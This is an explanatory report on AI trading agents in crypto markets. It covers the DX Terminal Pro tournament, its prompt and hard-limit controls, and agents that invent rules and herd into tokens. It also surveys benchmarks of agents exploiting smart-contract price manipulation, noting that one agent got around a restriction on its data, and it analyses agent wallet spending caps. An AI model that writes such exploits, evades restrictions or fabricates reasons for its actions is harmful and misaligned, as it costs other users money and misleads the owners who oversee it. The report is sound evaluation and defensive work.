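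News outlets can share a source too. In the review's simulation, requiring agents to confirm a fake headline with a second source stopped the crash it caused, as long as no second source repeated the headline. When the check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, as it might if one outlet copied another, the market still crashed in 80% to 100% of runs.

Wang and Saxena tested adding more models as a defense. When three analyst models discussed the news with one another before a trade, false information changed 74% of decisions, compared with 75% for a single model. When the analysts reported separately to another model, which summarized their views for the trader, the rate fell to 9%. The test covered eight stocks, and the agent would have traded only one of them without an attack, so the test is weak evidence on whether this arrangement also blocks good trades. All three analysts read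 the same news feed, so they could question a false story but had no second source to check it against. Wang and Saxena recommend independent news feeds but did not test them.

An agent that waits for a second source misses the first minutes after genuine news. If the agent takes four minutes to decide, it loses little by waiting, because the market will usually have moved by then.

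## DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents trading in one market

DX Terminal Pro was a tournament in which trading agents managed real money in 3,505 separate vaults on the Base blockchain from 26 February to 18 March 2026. DXRG, the research group that ran it, gave every agent the same language model and market data. Users could not choose ordinary trades themselves. In testing before the launch, agents often misread correct information. During the tournament, they often bought or sold the same token at about the same time, although they could not message each other.

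Most of the evidence comes from DXRG. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, published in April, describes the system and its testing. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), published in September by the same seven authors, adds the financial results.

### How the tournament worked

Each vault held one user's ether. The agents traded 12 memecoins in pools on Uniswap, and nobody else could trade these tokens until the tournament ended. DXRG's software called the model, Qwen3-235B, 12 to 15 times an hour for each vault. Every call had to end in a buy, a sell, or a recorded observation with no trade.

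The agents made 7.5 million model calls, which led to roughly 300,000 on-chain actions and about $20 million of trading. A vault that was active throughout accounted for more than 6,000 calls, but the average was about 2,170, so many agents must have started late, paused or left early.

Each swap cost 2.3%, far more than most exchanges charge. If an agent spent 1 ETH on a token and sold it at the same price, it got back 0.977 × 0.977, or 0.955 ETH. The token had to rise by almost 5% for the agent to break even. Ten such round trips would use up 37% of the money.

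At set times, the tournament also eliminated the token with the lowest market value, a process DXRG called reaping. The ether in that token's pool went toward buying the leading token, and holders of the eliminated token received compensation from a reserve. The last remaining token then opened to public trading.

Users had deposited $6.1 million by the second day, according to a DXRG press release (2026). Over the three weeks, they deposited 4,984 ETH, or about $10 million at prices then. Trading agents rarely have this much money or this clear a record. The vault contracts left ordinary trades to the agents, so it is less uncertain who made a trade than it was for Yu and colleagues.

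### What users could still do

Users kept several powers over their vaults:

- They could deposit ether and withdraw any that was not invested in tokens.
- They could adjust five settings, each on a scale of 1 to 5: trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification.
- They could write strategies in ordinary language, each with a priority and an expiry date. DXRG's instructions for vault owners, published as skills.sh's *dx-terminal-pro*, allow eight active strategies of up to 1,024 characters.
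- They could pause the agent, close the vault or order an emergency sale of its tokens.

Users could in effect request trades, so the press release's claim that they could not intervene is too strong. Under its prompt, the model had to carry out high-priority orders such as "sell 50%" as soon as possible, and a user could expect the trade at the next call, about five minutes later. The release's statement that users could withdraw at any time applied only to uninvested ether. Someone whose money was in a falling token had to either get the agent to sell or use the emergency sale.

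No one approved trades in advance. After a trade settled, users could read the agent's stated reasons for it and change the agent's instructions.

### Instructions in the prompt and hard limits

Some of the controls on the settings page were only instructions to the model, while DXRG's software or the vault contract enforced others.

| Control | How it worked | If the model ignored it |
|---|---|---|
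| The five settings | Text in the prompt | The trade could still go through |
| The user's strategies | Text in the prompt | The trade could still go through |
| Maximum trade, from 5% to 100% of the vault's ether | Hard limit | The trade could not settle |
| Maximum slippage, from 0.1% to 50% | Hard limit | The trade could not settle |
| List of permitted tokens | Hard limit | The trade could not settle |
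| Ban on withdrawals and on changing settings | The agent had no permission | The agent could not act |

Suppose a vault holds 2 ETH, and its owner has set the maximum trade at 25% and included an instruction in a strategy never to spend more than 0.1 ETH at once. If the model attempts a 1 ETH trade, the software rejects it because the maximum is 0.5 ETH. A 0.4 ETH trade would pass that check even though it breaks the owner's instruction. The trade-size setting wouldn't block it either, because it is only guidance to the model on how much to spend.

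The hard limits could also be very loose. A user could set the maximum trade at 100% and the slippage at 50%. Even a low maximum applied to each trade separately, and the agent could trade again a few minutes later.

The ban on withdrawals was stricter. The agent could submit swaps but could not send tokens to another person or call arbitrary contracts. This rule would have prevented both Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift and the transfer from Grok's wallet. Strangers also had few ways to influence the agents, because the prompt contained market data, the vault's records and its owner's instructions, but no news or social media posts.

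These protections did not apply to the owner's private key. DXRG's instructions showed owners how to let a second AI agent use that key to manage the vault. An automated security scan, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *dx-terminal-pro* (2026), rated this setup high risk because the second agent could withdraw ether and rewrite the trading agent's strategy. It was also open to prompt injection. Few people seem to have used the setup, since the page shows three installations a week.

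### How well the prompt settings worked

The settings influenced how often the agents traded and how much they spent. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of calls, and those on the highest in 16.8%. Agents on the smallest trade-size setting spent about 2% of their available ether on a purchase, compared with about 95% on the largest.

A user's strategy could still work against a setting. At the lowest activity level, agents whose strategies pushed them to trade did so in 3.95% of calls, compared with 1.51% for the others. The higher rate was more than twice the lower one, and no software enforced a maximum. Barton and colleagues treat this as evidence that the settings acted as constraints, because even the higher rate was low.

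The opposite happened in DXRG's next system, whose agents trade on the exchange Hyperliquid, mostly with simulated money. It offers the same five settings, but strategies routinely overrode the one for trading frequency. In both systems, moving a slider to 1 only gave the model one more instruction to weigh against the rest, though a user may reasonably think it sets a limit.

The Hyperliquid agents also trade with leverage, so a big enough price move forces their positions to close at a loss. DXRG tried to make them more careful by having the model calculate, before it opened a position, how far the price would have to move to force a closure. Agents stated this distance in 45% of cases but still took positions of the same size. Positions for which they stated it were forced to close 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues think agents mainly did the calculation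 when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so the calculation itself may not have done any harm.

Automatic exits worked better. The researchers estimate that closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, although the agents would still have lost money overall. Software can enforce an exit rule without the model or the user having to remember it, but someone has to check that the software is running. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

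### What 99.9% settlement success measures

DXRG reports that 99.9% of valid transactions settled. A transaction counted as valid only if the model's output was readable, passed DXRG's checks and was sent to the blockchain. The figure excludes outputs that failed before being sent.

The published settlement rate does not show how many proposals the software's checks stopped, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 trades. The software cannot read 50 and rejects another 150 for breaking a limit. It submits the other 800, and 799 settle. The settlement rate is 99.9%, even though about a fifth of the proposals failed.

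The rate also doesn't measure whether a trade was sensible. If an agent bought a token for no good reason and lost half its money, the trade still counted as a success as long as it settled. Lobstar Wilde's transfer would also have counted as a success. Barton and colleagues note that the figure comes only from DXRG's internal records.

The April paper contains another 99.9% figure, which comes from a laboratory test of how often a model could construct a correct swap and also doesn't describe the tournament. Claude 4 was correct 87% of the time and Claude 4.6 was correct 96% of the time, and DXRG's added checks and instructions raised the rate to 99.9%.

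### Misreading correct information

DXRG's agents made errors with accurate data and genuine rules, unlike the agents in the false-data experiments, which often made bad trades because someone had changed what they read. DXRG found these errors before launch, during 24 revisions of the prompt. It tested different versions of the prompt on the same 3,000 saved situations and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning.

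#### Invented rules

In one test, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2." An invented rule could persist because each prompt included the agent's recent decisions and reasons. If the model wrote that Rule A required a sale, it could read that five minutes later and treat Rule A as an established rule, and every sale that followed would cost another 2.3%.

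DXRG removed wording that sounded like law, told the model that past decisions were not precedents and banned invented rules. In testing, the share of sales involving fabrication then fell to 3%. In the tournament, Barton and colleagues found fabrication in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% by the end, and in 41% to 54% of decisions to do nothing throughout. The test counted only sales, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the new instructions clearly did not solve the problem.

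The hard limits couldn't catch these trades, because a sale based on a rule the agent made up has the same token, amount and price as a sale made for a good reason.

#### The position of one sentence

The prompt included the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees." Agents mentioned the fee in 3% of the reasoning samples when this sentence was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74% after DXRG moved it to the first. The wording, model and market data were the same.

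The same revision also introduced the activity targets described below, which may have contributed to the rise. But those targets did not mention fees, so they are unlikely to explain much of such a large increase.

Many agents stopped trading when the fee was at the top. Fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to do nothing. DXRG then put the fee next to a statement that these tokens typically moved 10% to 50% a day, and that share fell below 10%.

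DXRG calls the earlier behavior "fee paralysis," but the tests did not show that trading more would have been profitable. Most vaults later lost money, so some of the agents that refused to pay the 2.3% fee may have been right.

#### Numbers that became targets

DXRG wanted agents on lower activity settings to trade less, so it gave each setting a minimum share of calls in which the agent should do nothing. The model treated these minimums as targets. Agents on setting 5, the most active, traded in 8.3% of calls, less often than those on setting 3 (10.7%) or setting 4 (12.9%). After DXRG replaced the percentages with comparisons in words, agents on higher settings again traded more.

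Similarly, when the prompt allowed agents to put "up to 33%" of their money in a token, some treated the maximum as a target and kept trading to get back to it. Others treated the five-minute interval between calls as a market signal and gave the time since their last trade as a reason to trade again.

#### Selling before a payout

The misreading that appears to have been the most costly involved DOGPANTS, a token that was about to be eliminated. Its price crashed, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders within three hours. The price was real, but holders were also owed compensation that the price chart did not show.

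Suppose an agent holds DOGPANTS that have fallen in value from 1 ETH to 0.3 ETH. Selling would bring in about 0.29 ETH after the fee, so the agent should keep the tokens if the compensation is worth 0.5 ETH but sell if it is worth only 0.2 ETH. The agent needs to compare the sale proceeds with the compensation, but the prompt had emphasized the crash.

DXRG rewrote the prompt to explain the payout before the price. The share of ether that agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% in the affected test group. This shows that the new text changed the agents' behavior, but not that they earned more. The final prompt favored holding, because it warned that a sale could forfeit compensation and add fees, although DXRG says it left the decision to the model.

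#### How far to trust the stated reasons

DXRG identified many of these errors from the model's written explanations, which may not reflect the actual causes of its decisions. In a separate test called MEMEbench, DXRG swapped the tokens' names while keeping the market data the same. Models chose tokens named after animals more often than other tokens, even though their explanations cited market data. The findings about how often agents traded are more reliable because they don't depend on the model's explanations.

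### How agents herd without communicating

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, they made 441 purchases in a minute. In the largest rush to sell, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median of 9.5 seconds between sales.

The agents could not talk to each other, but each one's trades changed what the others read. The prompt listed every token's recent price changes, trading volume, net purchases and number of traders. When some agents bought FEET, all these numbers went up. At their next call, other agents saw a token that was rising and attracting buyers, so some bought it too. Their purchases raised the numbers again for the next agents. The same process can run in reverse once people or agents start to sell.

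DXRG's software made about four calls a second on average across all the vaults, so roughly 40 agents made a decision in any 9.5-second period. Only one of them had to sell POOPCOIN to produce the short gap between sales, so the gap doesn't mean that agents reacted to each other within seconds.

During the tournament, DXRG counted 3,878 sell cascades, which it defines as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many would occur by chance. If the 300,000 actions were all trades, half of them sales, and spread evenly over 12 tokens, each token would be sold about four times every ten minutes, or about eight times once only six tokens were left. Some busy periods would then reach ten sales even if the agents ignored one another.

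The agents' holdings also became more alike, with the average overlap between two vaults rising from 0.304 to 0.473. DXRG calculated overlap by dividing the number of tokens that both vaults held by the number of different tokens held across the two. If one vault holds FEET, POOPCOIN and DOGPANTS and another holds only FEET and POOPCOIN, the overlap is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Imitation may have contributed to the rise, but the tournament would have raised the average anyway by removing tokens and compensating their holders with the leading one.

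### Buying and selling at the same time

DXRG also found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. The agents shared a model but had different settings, holdings and instructions, so they could respond to the same price in opposite ways.

This is weaker evidence against herding than it may seem, because a single sale among many purchases makes a period count as two-sided. Suppose 50 agents trade a token in five minutes and each independently has a 90% chance of buying. The chance that at least one sells is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, so the period would almost always count as two-sided even though about nine in ten agents were buying.

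The few sellers also would not stop the price from rising, because a Uniswap pool's price depends on the net inflow of ether, which the 92.9% figure does not measure.

### Why the study cannot isolate the cause

The agents may plausibly have rushed into FEET because they were reacting to one another's trades, but there are other possible explanations. The shared model may have been biased toward that kind of token, or the shared prompt may have drawn attention to it. Users could read each other's strategies on the blockchain and may have written similar ones. The agents may also have reacted separately to the same early rise in price.

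DXRG used the same model, prompt and software for all vaults throughout the tournament. This makes it easier to compare users' settings, but there was no group of agents with a different model or prompt to show whether those agents would also have bought FEET. There was also no group of human traders in the same market, and people rush into rising memecoins too.

The Hyperliquid system provides better evidence about one possible cause, the layout of the prompt. Its prompt lists the three assets that have risen most, but not the fourth. Agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, even though market conditions for the two were similar. The layout of a shared prompt can therefore steer many agents toward the same assets. This doesn't show how much layout mattered for FEET, because agents traded it in a different market with a different prompt.

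Sharing a model may affect the agents' choices less than it seems to. In another test, DXRG repeated the same Hyperliquid situations three times and required the model to trade. Two newer Qwen models changed their choice of asset or direction in about 90% to 95% of the situations. If the older Qwen model the agents shared was equally inconsistent, it would not have led 1,544 of them to one token unless something in the prompt, such as a large price rise, made that token stand out.

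DXRG saved the prompts, so it could test this directly. Researchers could take the prompts from 1 March, change FEET's volume and number of traders, and ask the same model to decide again. If far fewer agents bought FEET, the numbers produced by other agents' trades probably caused the original buying. Researchers could also change the token's name or use a different model.

Joining a rush did not seem to be profitable. In a sample of 4,096 trades from the tournament, results were about 0.04% worse for each percentage point the price had already moved in the trade's direction over the previous four hours. This effect is small next to the 2.3% fee. Of the vaults that bought FEET on its launch day and still held it when DXRG checked, 89% were losing money, but that was only 82 of the 908 buyers.

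### Profits, and what outsiders can check

Only 16.2% of vaults finished with a profit. The median return was 0.492, so half of the vaults returned less than 49.2% of what was deposited in them. Yet users withdrew 4,589 ETH in total, or 92% of deposits. The overall percentage could be higher than the median because the largest vaults lost a smaller share of their ether, or because users withdrew a lot of ether that their agents had never traded.

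Some groups did better. Of the 87 owners who used the settings and strategy page but never chatted with their agent, 41% made a profit. Users who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, were profitable 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to pick winners. Vaults with strategies mostly in Chinese did better than those with strategies mostly in English.

*Operating-Layer Controls* acknowledges that these comparisons are observational. Users chose how to control their agents, and those who wrote precise exit rules may have been more experienced traders. The 41% is also the highest rate DXRG found among several groups, so it may be partly luck. The Chinese strategies differed from the others in how specific they were and how actively their owners traded, so the result does not show that the model understood Chinese better.

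Some users may not have been trying to profit from trading. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) reports that participants could claim extra tokens afterwards, and that 80% of the weighting depended on how much their vault had traded. That would have rewarded users for making their agents trade more, even at a loss. No other source confirms the report, and the review gets basic facts wrong, including the number of tokens in the tournament.

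DXRG designed the system, ran it, chose what to measure and wrote both papers. It has a reason to present the system as reliable, although it also published the median loss and retracted three claims from its wider research. No independent analysis of the tournament's on-chain record appears to have been published. The trades, deposits, settings and strategies are public, so an outsider could recalculate how many vaults made a profit and compare the sell cascades with what chance would produce. The blockchain does not record the trades that DXRG's software rejected, so checking how often the model failed would require the company's logs.

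## A test of whether agents can profit by moving the price they read

When the agents in DX Terminal Pro traded, they changed the prices that other agents read. An agent seeking profit could also move a price on purpose, to exploit a lending contract that values collateral at a pool's current price. The contract's other users would bear the loss.

In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason report a 2026 test of whether an ordinary coding agent can profit from such a weakness. They work at a16z crypto, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in the crypto industry and so has a financial interest in how safe DeFi appears to be.

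### Three results from the same 20 attacks

The test used 20 past attacks on Ethereum that are listed as price manipulation in DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of reconstructed exploits. The agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, running GPT-5.4. For each case it received the address of the target contract, a private copy of the blockchain and standard tools for writing and testing blockchain programs. Its task was to find the price-manipulation weakness and write a program to exploit it. Park and Gleason counted a profit above $100 on the copy as a success.

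| What the agent had | Successes |
|---|---|
| Tools, and access to records of the original attacks | 10 of 20 |
| Tools only | 2 of 20 |
| Tools and written procedures | 14 of 20 |

Park and Gleason checked how the agent had reached its first result, 10 out of 20. They had given it a block explorer, a service for looking up blockchain records, so that it could read the contracts' code. The agent had also used the explorer to find the real attacker's transaction and modeled its own program on that. That score therefore measures how well the agent could reproduce an attack from a record, which doesn't exist until the attack has taken place.

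After Park and Gleason cut off access to the later records, the agent succeeded twice. With so few cases, its true success rate on similar attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. GPT-5.4's training data may also have included descriptions of some of these attacks, so the two successes could overstate its ability on new contracts.

For the third run, Park and Gleason had an AI analyze each of the 20 incidents. They sorted the weaknesses into general patterns and wrote a step-by-step procedure for the agent, with templates for several kinds of attack. Then they tested the agent on the same 20 incidents. The procedure left out details specific to each case, but it still covered every type of weakness in the test.

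The researchers deliberately based the procedures on the answers, to find out whether the agent lacked only knowledge. It still failed six times, so it must have lacked something else too. But the 14 successes don't show how it would do on a new contract. To measure that, researchers could write the procedures from ten incidents and test the agent on the other ten. Seven successes would suggest that the procedures teach something general, while only one would suggest that they mostly pass on the answers.

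A real attacker can study old incidents too, and new attacks often resemble old ones. With good procedures, the success rate on new cases probably lies between the second and third results, but the test does not show where.

### Finding the weakness but not the profit

Park and Gleason say the agent identified the weakness in every case where it failed. This is less impressive because the instructions had told it what kind of weakness to look for. In one case, the agent tried a way of moving the price that had no effect and, in some runs, concluded that the price was safe.

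Manipulating a price isn't always profitable. In the pool described earlier, a purchase of 200,000 USDC raised the price of ether from 2,000 to 2,420 USDC. A contract that lends up to 80% of the collateral's value would then lend 1,936 USDC against each ether. Since the ether is worth 2,000 USDC, a borrower who kept the loan and gave up the collateral would lose money. To profit, the borrower would need a false price above 2,500 USDC and a gain larger than the cost of moving the price.

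The agent often got this kind of calculation wrong. In one case, it looked at several lending markets separately and decided that none would cover the cost, whereas the real attacker had made money by combining them. In another, it overlooked the asset the attacker had taken and concluded that nothing was worth borrowing. In a third, it found the right strategy but rejected it because it underestimated the profit.

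Park and Gleason first set the profit threshold for success at $10,000. The agent gave up on attacks that had caused more than $1 million in real-world damage because it estimated that they could not make $10,000. When the threshold was lowered to $100, the agent pursued the same strategies for longer and succeeded more often. Some of its failures therefore came from poor estimates of profit, and Park and Gleason suggest that mathematical optimization tools could help. If ordinary software can make up for this weakness, the low success rate may not last long.

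### Later models and other tests

Other benchmarks cover more kinds of flaws in smart contracts, and their headline results don't separate price manipulation from the rest.

In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 real incidents, 23% of them price manipulation, and tested how well agents could exploit 200 of the incidents. They told each agent the type of flaw and the function that contained it, and where possible they used models with safety filters switched off. The score is the agent's profit as a share of the original attacker's, capped at 100%. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7%, GPT-5.4 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 42.3%.

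GPT-5.4's 43.3% score in *CyberChainBench* is not comparable with its two successes out of 20 in the a16z test. Huang and colleagues told it where the flaw was, and many of their cases needed only a single step. The two tests also score results differently. If the original attacker took $1 million and the agent takes $200,000, the agent scores 20% in *CyberChainBench* but gets a full success under Park and Gleason's rule.

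SCONE-bench measures how much money an agent could steal. With Anthropic's support, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built it from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent must find the flaw itself and gets eight tries at each contract. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that attackers had exploited after the model's training data ended.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an updated version of the benchmark, with 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, carried out all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. This is strong evidence of progress in exploitation generally, though Anthropic made the model and helped develop the benchmark. Park and Gleason planned to run their own test on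 Mythos Preview, which would show more directly whether it can manipulate prices.

EVMbench, from OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec, tests agents on flaws from audit contests, in which reviewers compete to find mistakes in code. Agents exploited up to 72.2% of a selected subset of these flaws. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells audits, reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labeled high severity that no one could exploit in practice.

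Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested five models on 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026. The agents had six hours per incident and no hints. No model made a profit on any incident, although the best model found 65% of the graded flaws in a separate detection test. One of the three researchers works at BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, and the paper recommends that human auditors work alongside agents.

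| Test | Cases | Told about the flaw | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Gleason | 20 price manipulations | Type | Profit above $100 | GPT-5.4: 2 of 20 without procedures |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 exploits of several types | Type and location | Share of the attacker's profit | GPT-5.5: 43.7% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 exploits from 2026 | Nothing | Money taken, best of eight tries | Mythos Preview: all 12, $35 million |
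| Peng and colleagues | 22 exploits from 2026 | Nothing | Any net profit | Five models: 0 of 110 |

Better models can't fully explain the gap between the last two rows. Opus 4.5 exploited 65% of the recent contracts in SCONE-bench, but its successor, Opus 4.6, exploited none of the incidents Peng and colleagues chose. Both the incidents and the conditions differed. According to Xiao and colleagues, SCONE-bench gives the agent a million ether or the equivalent in another blockchain's currency. Peng and colleagues' agents had to raise the capital for an attack themselves, and they struggled with steps such as arranging flash loans. This difference matters particularly for price manipulation, which often needs a lot of capital.

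Repeated tries also raise the chance of succeeding at least once. An agent with a 20% chance on each independent try has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight (1 − 0.8⁸). Allowing several tries is realistic because an attacker can practice on a private copy of the blockchain and submit only the version that works.

Dollar totals depend heavily on a few large cases. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average score in *CyberChainBench*, but GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million and GPT-5.4 $25.3 million. In Xiao and colleagues' results for recent exploits, two contracts accounted for 92% of the value.

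All these tests used previously attacked contracts or known flaws. Xiao and colleagues also ran agents on simulated copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the margin was small. Neither flaw involved moving a pool's price.

### Would an agent told only to make money do this?

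The researchers instructed their agents to exploit the contracts, so the results show what agents can do on request, not what a trading agent would do if its owner asked only for a good return. The a16z test gives mixed evidence on that question, because the agent sometimes refused to write an exploit but once got around a restriction on its data.

An agent also needs tools that let it profit from moving a price. The agents in these tests could write and run their own programs, but those in DX Terminal Pro could only swap permitted tokens. The DX Terminal Pro agents could therefore move a pool's price but could not borrow from a lending contract that relied on it.

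An experiment on whether agents are inclined to manipulate prices would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary trading, since any large order moves the price. Researchers could give an agent a normal trading goal in two simulated markets, one where a lending contract uses the pool's current price and one where it uses a price that is hard to manipulate. If the agent placed the same large orders in both markets, the price movement would probably be a side effect of trading. If it pushed the price up and then borrowed only in the market with the vulnerable lender, that would be evidence of manipulation. Repeating the test with an explicit ban on exploiting flaws would show whether an instruction is enough to prevent manipulation.

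Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* that trading systems built on AI agents can drift into "manipulation-like behavior" when their stated goal is profit. They cite one conference paper for this, Byrd's *The accidental pump and dump* (2025). They don't describe Byrd's method, the market or how often the behavior occurred, so their summary isn't enough to estimate how likely a DeFi agent is to manipulate prices.

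Even a clear finding about pump-and-dump schemes might not carry over to DeFi lending. In a pump and dump, someone raises an asset's price and sells to other traders at the higher price, so the scheme needs buyers. Manipulating the price a lender uses doesn't require persuading other traders, because the lending contract uses whatever price it reads from the pool.

The survey's broader evidence for this kind of risk is also weak. It lists two works as direct evidence that problems with agents can spread to markets, but judging by their titles, one is about what AI shopping agents buy and the other argues for agents that represent users instead of platforms.

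No public report appears to document a trading agent that was told only to make money and then manipulated a price to exploit a contract. At Moonwell, bots and people profited from a false price, but that price came from a faulty setting in the service itself. An attacker took about $1,000 by exploiting one of the two new flaws from Xiao and colleagues' scan, four days after the agents found it. The researchers describe this as an independent attack and do not attribute it to an AI.

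The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the ledger doesn't show whether a language model planned an attack. Xiao and colleagues write that the exploits of 2025 were "presumably" the work of skilled human attackers. To show that an agent manipulated a price without being asked to, investigators would need its instructions and logs as well as the transactions.

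## Wallet limits and how much loss they rule out

Several companies now offer agent wallets with hard limits. One of them, Cobo, which also stores crypto assets for customers, publishes detailed documentation for its Agentic Wallet.

Suppose an agent uses this wallet to manage 200,000 USDC. The owner allows trades of up to $10,000 each and $40,000 in total over any 24 hours, and wants to approve any trade above $5,000. These limits rule out some losses, but the owner can still lose far more than $10,000.

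### One purchase through the controls

Before buying $10,000 worth of ether on Uniswap, the agent proposes what Cobo calls a pact, which sets out the task, the plan, the limits and when the permission ends. According to Cobo's *Pacts*, the owner's approval gives the agent a key to Cobo's service that works for one wallet and only until the pact ends.

The temporary key cannot sign transactions by itself. Under Cobo's *Terms and Conditions of Services*, everyday signing requires two shares of the wallet's private key, one on the agent's machine and one in Cobo's systems. Cobo can therefore enforce a limit by refusing to sign with its share. This arrangement starts only when the owner pairs the wallet with a phone app. Until then, according to Cobo's *Introduction*, the agent owns the wallet and has no restrictions.

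When the agent submits the purchase, Cobo's software makes the three checks listed in Cobo's *Policy engine*:

1. Does the pact cover this type of operation?
2. Do its rules permit this blockchain, contract and amount?
3. Would the purchase push spending over a running total?

The software then allows the request, denies it or holds it for the owner. It also denies any request that no rule covers.

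The second check uses allowlists, lists of permitted contracts, tokens and addresses. Uniswap can take USDC from a wallet only after the wallet has approved an amount through the USDC contract, so the owner has to list both that contract and Uniswap's trading contract. It is easy to permit too much, because a rule that names a contract but no function permits every function in it, according to Cobo's *Pact policies and completion conditions*. The USDC contract has a function for sending USDC to anyone, so such a rule could let the agent send the owner's USDC to any address, unless Cobo's software recognizes the call as a transfer. The owner can avoid this by permitting only the USDC contract's approval function.

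Uniswap's swap function also has a recipient field, so an agent could buy ether from a permitted contract and have it sent to a stranger's address. Cobo's rules can check named parameters on Ethereum and similar blockchains. But Uniswap's current function packs its fields into a single parameter, and Cobo documents a way to check packed fields only for signed messages.

The agent has to set a minimum output for the swap. The model chooses the amount, and Uniswap's contract enforces it. Cobo's *Uniswap V3 Swap*, a guide for agents, calls slippage the "agent's responsibility" and recommends getting a quote from the pool through a simulated call, then setting the minimum 1% to 2% below that quote for volatile tokens.

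Nothing in the guide stops a model that skips the simulation. Cobo offers a dry run, but it shows only whether the limits would permit a transaction, not what the trade would do to the wallet. *Architecture*, from the crypto wallet company MetaMask, describes an agent wallet whose software simulates each transaction before it executes, to find failures and unexpected changes.

Because the purchase is above $5,000, Cobo holds it until the owner approves or rejects it. If the owner does not respond in time, the request expires. The owner can also freeze the agent's access or revoke the pact, and Cobo will then reject the agent's next request.

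| Control | Who chooses it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary key | Owner, by approving the pact | Cobo |
| Allowlists | Owner | Cobo |
| Caps per trade and per day | Owner | Cobo |
| Minimum output | Model | Uniswap's contract |
| Simulated quote | Model | Model |
| Approval above $5,000 | Owner | Cobo |
| Freeze or revoke | Owner | Cobo |

Cobo enforces most of these controls, and the blockchain checks only the final signature. If Cobo's software made a mistake, or an attacker obtained both key shares, no contract would block the resulting transaction. A vault contract can enforce limits without relying on a company, but only if someone writes the limits into it. In TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, for example, the agent controls everything in the wallet until the owner withdraws the funds or cancels the agent's key.

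### Why a cap on each trade does not cap the total

Suppose an agent may use 5% of a vault in each trade and loses 3.3% of that amount to slippage and fees. One trade costs 0.05 × 0.033, or 0.165% of the vault, which seems harmless. After n trades, the fraction left is:

(1 − 0.05 × 0.033)ⁿ

At 15 trades an hour, the agent makes 360 trades a day, and about 55% of the vault is left. This can happen without the agent breaking its limit or the market moving against it. The figures are realistic for a fast agent in a market with high fees. DX Terminal Pro called its model up to 15 times an hour and charged 2.3% per swap, although its agents did not trade at every call.

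A fixed dollar cap does worse here because it does not shrink with the vault. If the agent with 200,000 USDC makes 360 trades of $10,000 and each trade costs $330, it loses $118,800 in total and has about 41% of its money left.

A daily cap limits this loss because it covers all trades together. If the agent may spend 20% of the vault a day, counting both purchases and sales, slippage and fees cost at most 0.20 × 0.033, or 0.66% of the vault a day. But the agent can still lose the full 20% if it spends it all on tokens that prove worthless.

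| Limits | Left after a day at a cost of 3.3% per trade | Left if every token bought is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 5% per trade, 360 trades | 55% | Almost nothing |
| 5% per trade and 20% per day | 99.34% | 80% |

The owner should use the right-hand column as the loss bound, because someone can create a worthless token and get an agent to buy it. An allowlist of established tokens makes this much less likely but does not rule it out.

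A daily cap also resets each day, so an agent that wastes $40,000 a day will have spent all 200,000 USDC after five days. Cobo's running totals can cover an hour, 24 hours, seven days or 30 days, and a pact can end once the agent has spent a set amount. In Cobo's example, a pact allows $200 per transaction and ends after $3,000 or 30 days. The owner can lose at most $3,000 under that pact, which is 15 times the per-transaction cap, plus network fees. If the owner then approves another pact on the same terms, another $3,000 is at risk.

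A cap's protection also depends on how the software counts spending. If a daily cap resets at midnight, the agent could spend $40,000 just before midnight and another $40,000 just after. Cobo's *Spend limits* describes rolling windows that cover the preceding 24 hours, which prevents this. According to Cobo's *What is a pact*, the software also reserves the amount of each request, so two requests sent at the same moment cannot both use the last $10,000 of the cap.

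An agent may keep trading after it reaches the cap on a single trade. Cobo's swap guide recommends splitting large swaps into smaller ones and retrying a denied request with an amount that complies. This is reasonable when the trade is sound, but an agent that has misunderstood something will repeat its mistake in smaller trades until it reaches a cap on the total amount traded.

### Limits that depend on a price

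To apply a limit in dollars, the wallet needs a price for each token. If the price is wrong, so is the limit:

value released = dollar limit × true price ÷ reported price

In February, Moonwell mistakenly valued one cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. If a wallet's price data contained the same error, a $1,000 limit would allow 1,000 ÷ 1.12, or about 893 cbETH, to leave the wallet, worth about $1.96 million. An error like Aave's, which undervalued a token by 2.85%, would allow only about $1,029 to leave. If the reported price is too high, the limit becomes too strict and blocks legitimate trades.

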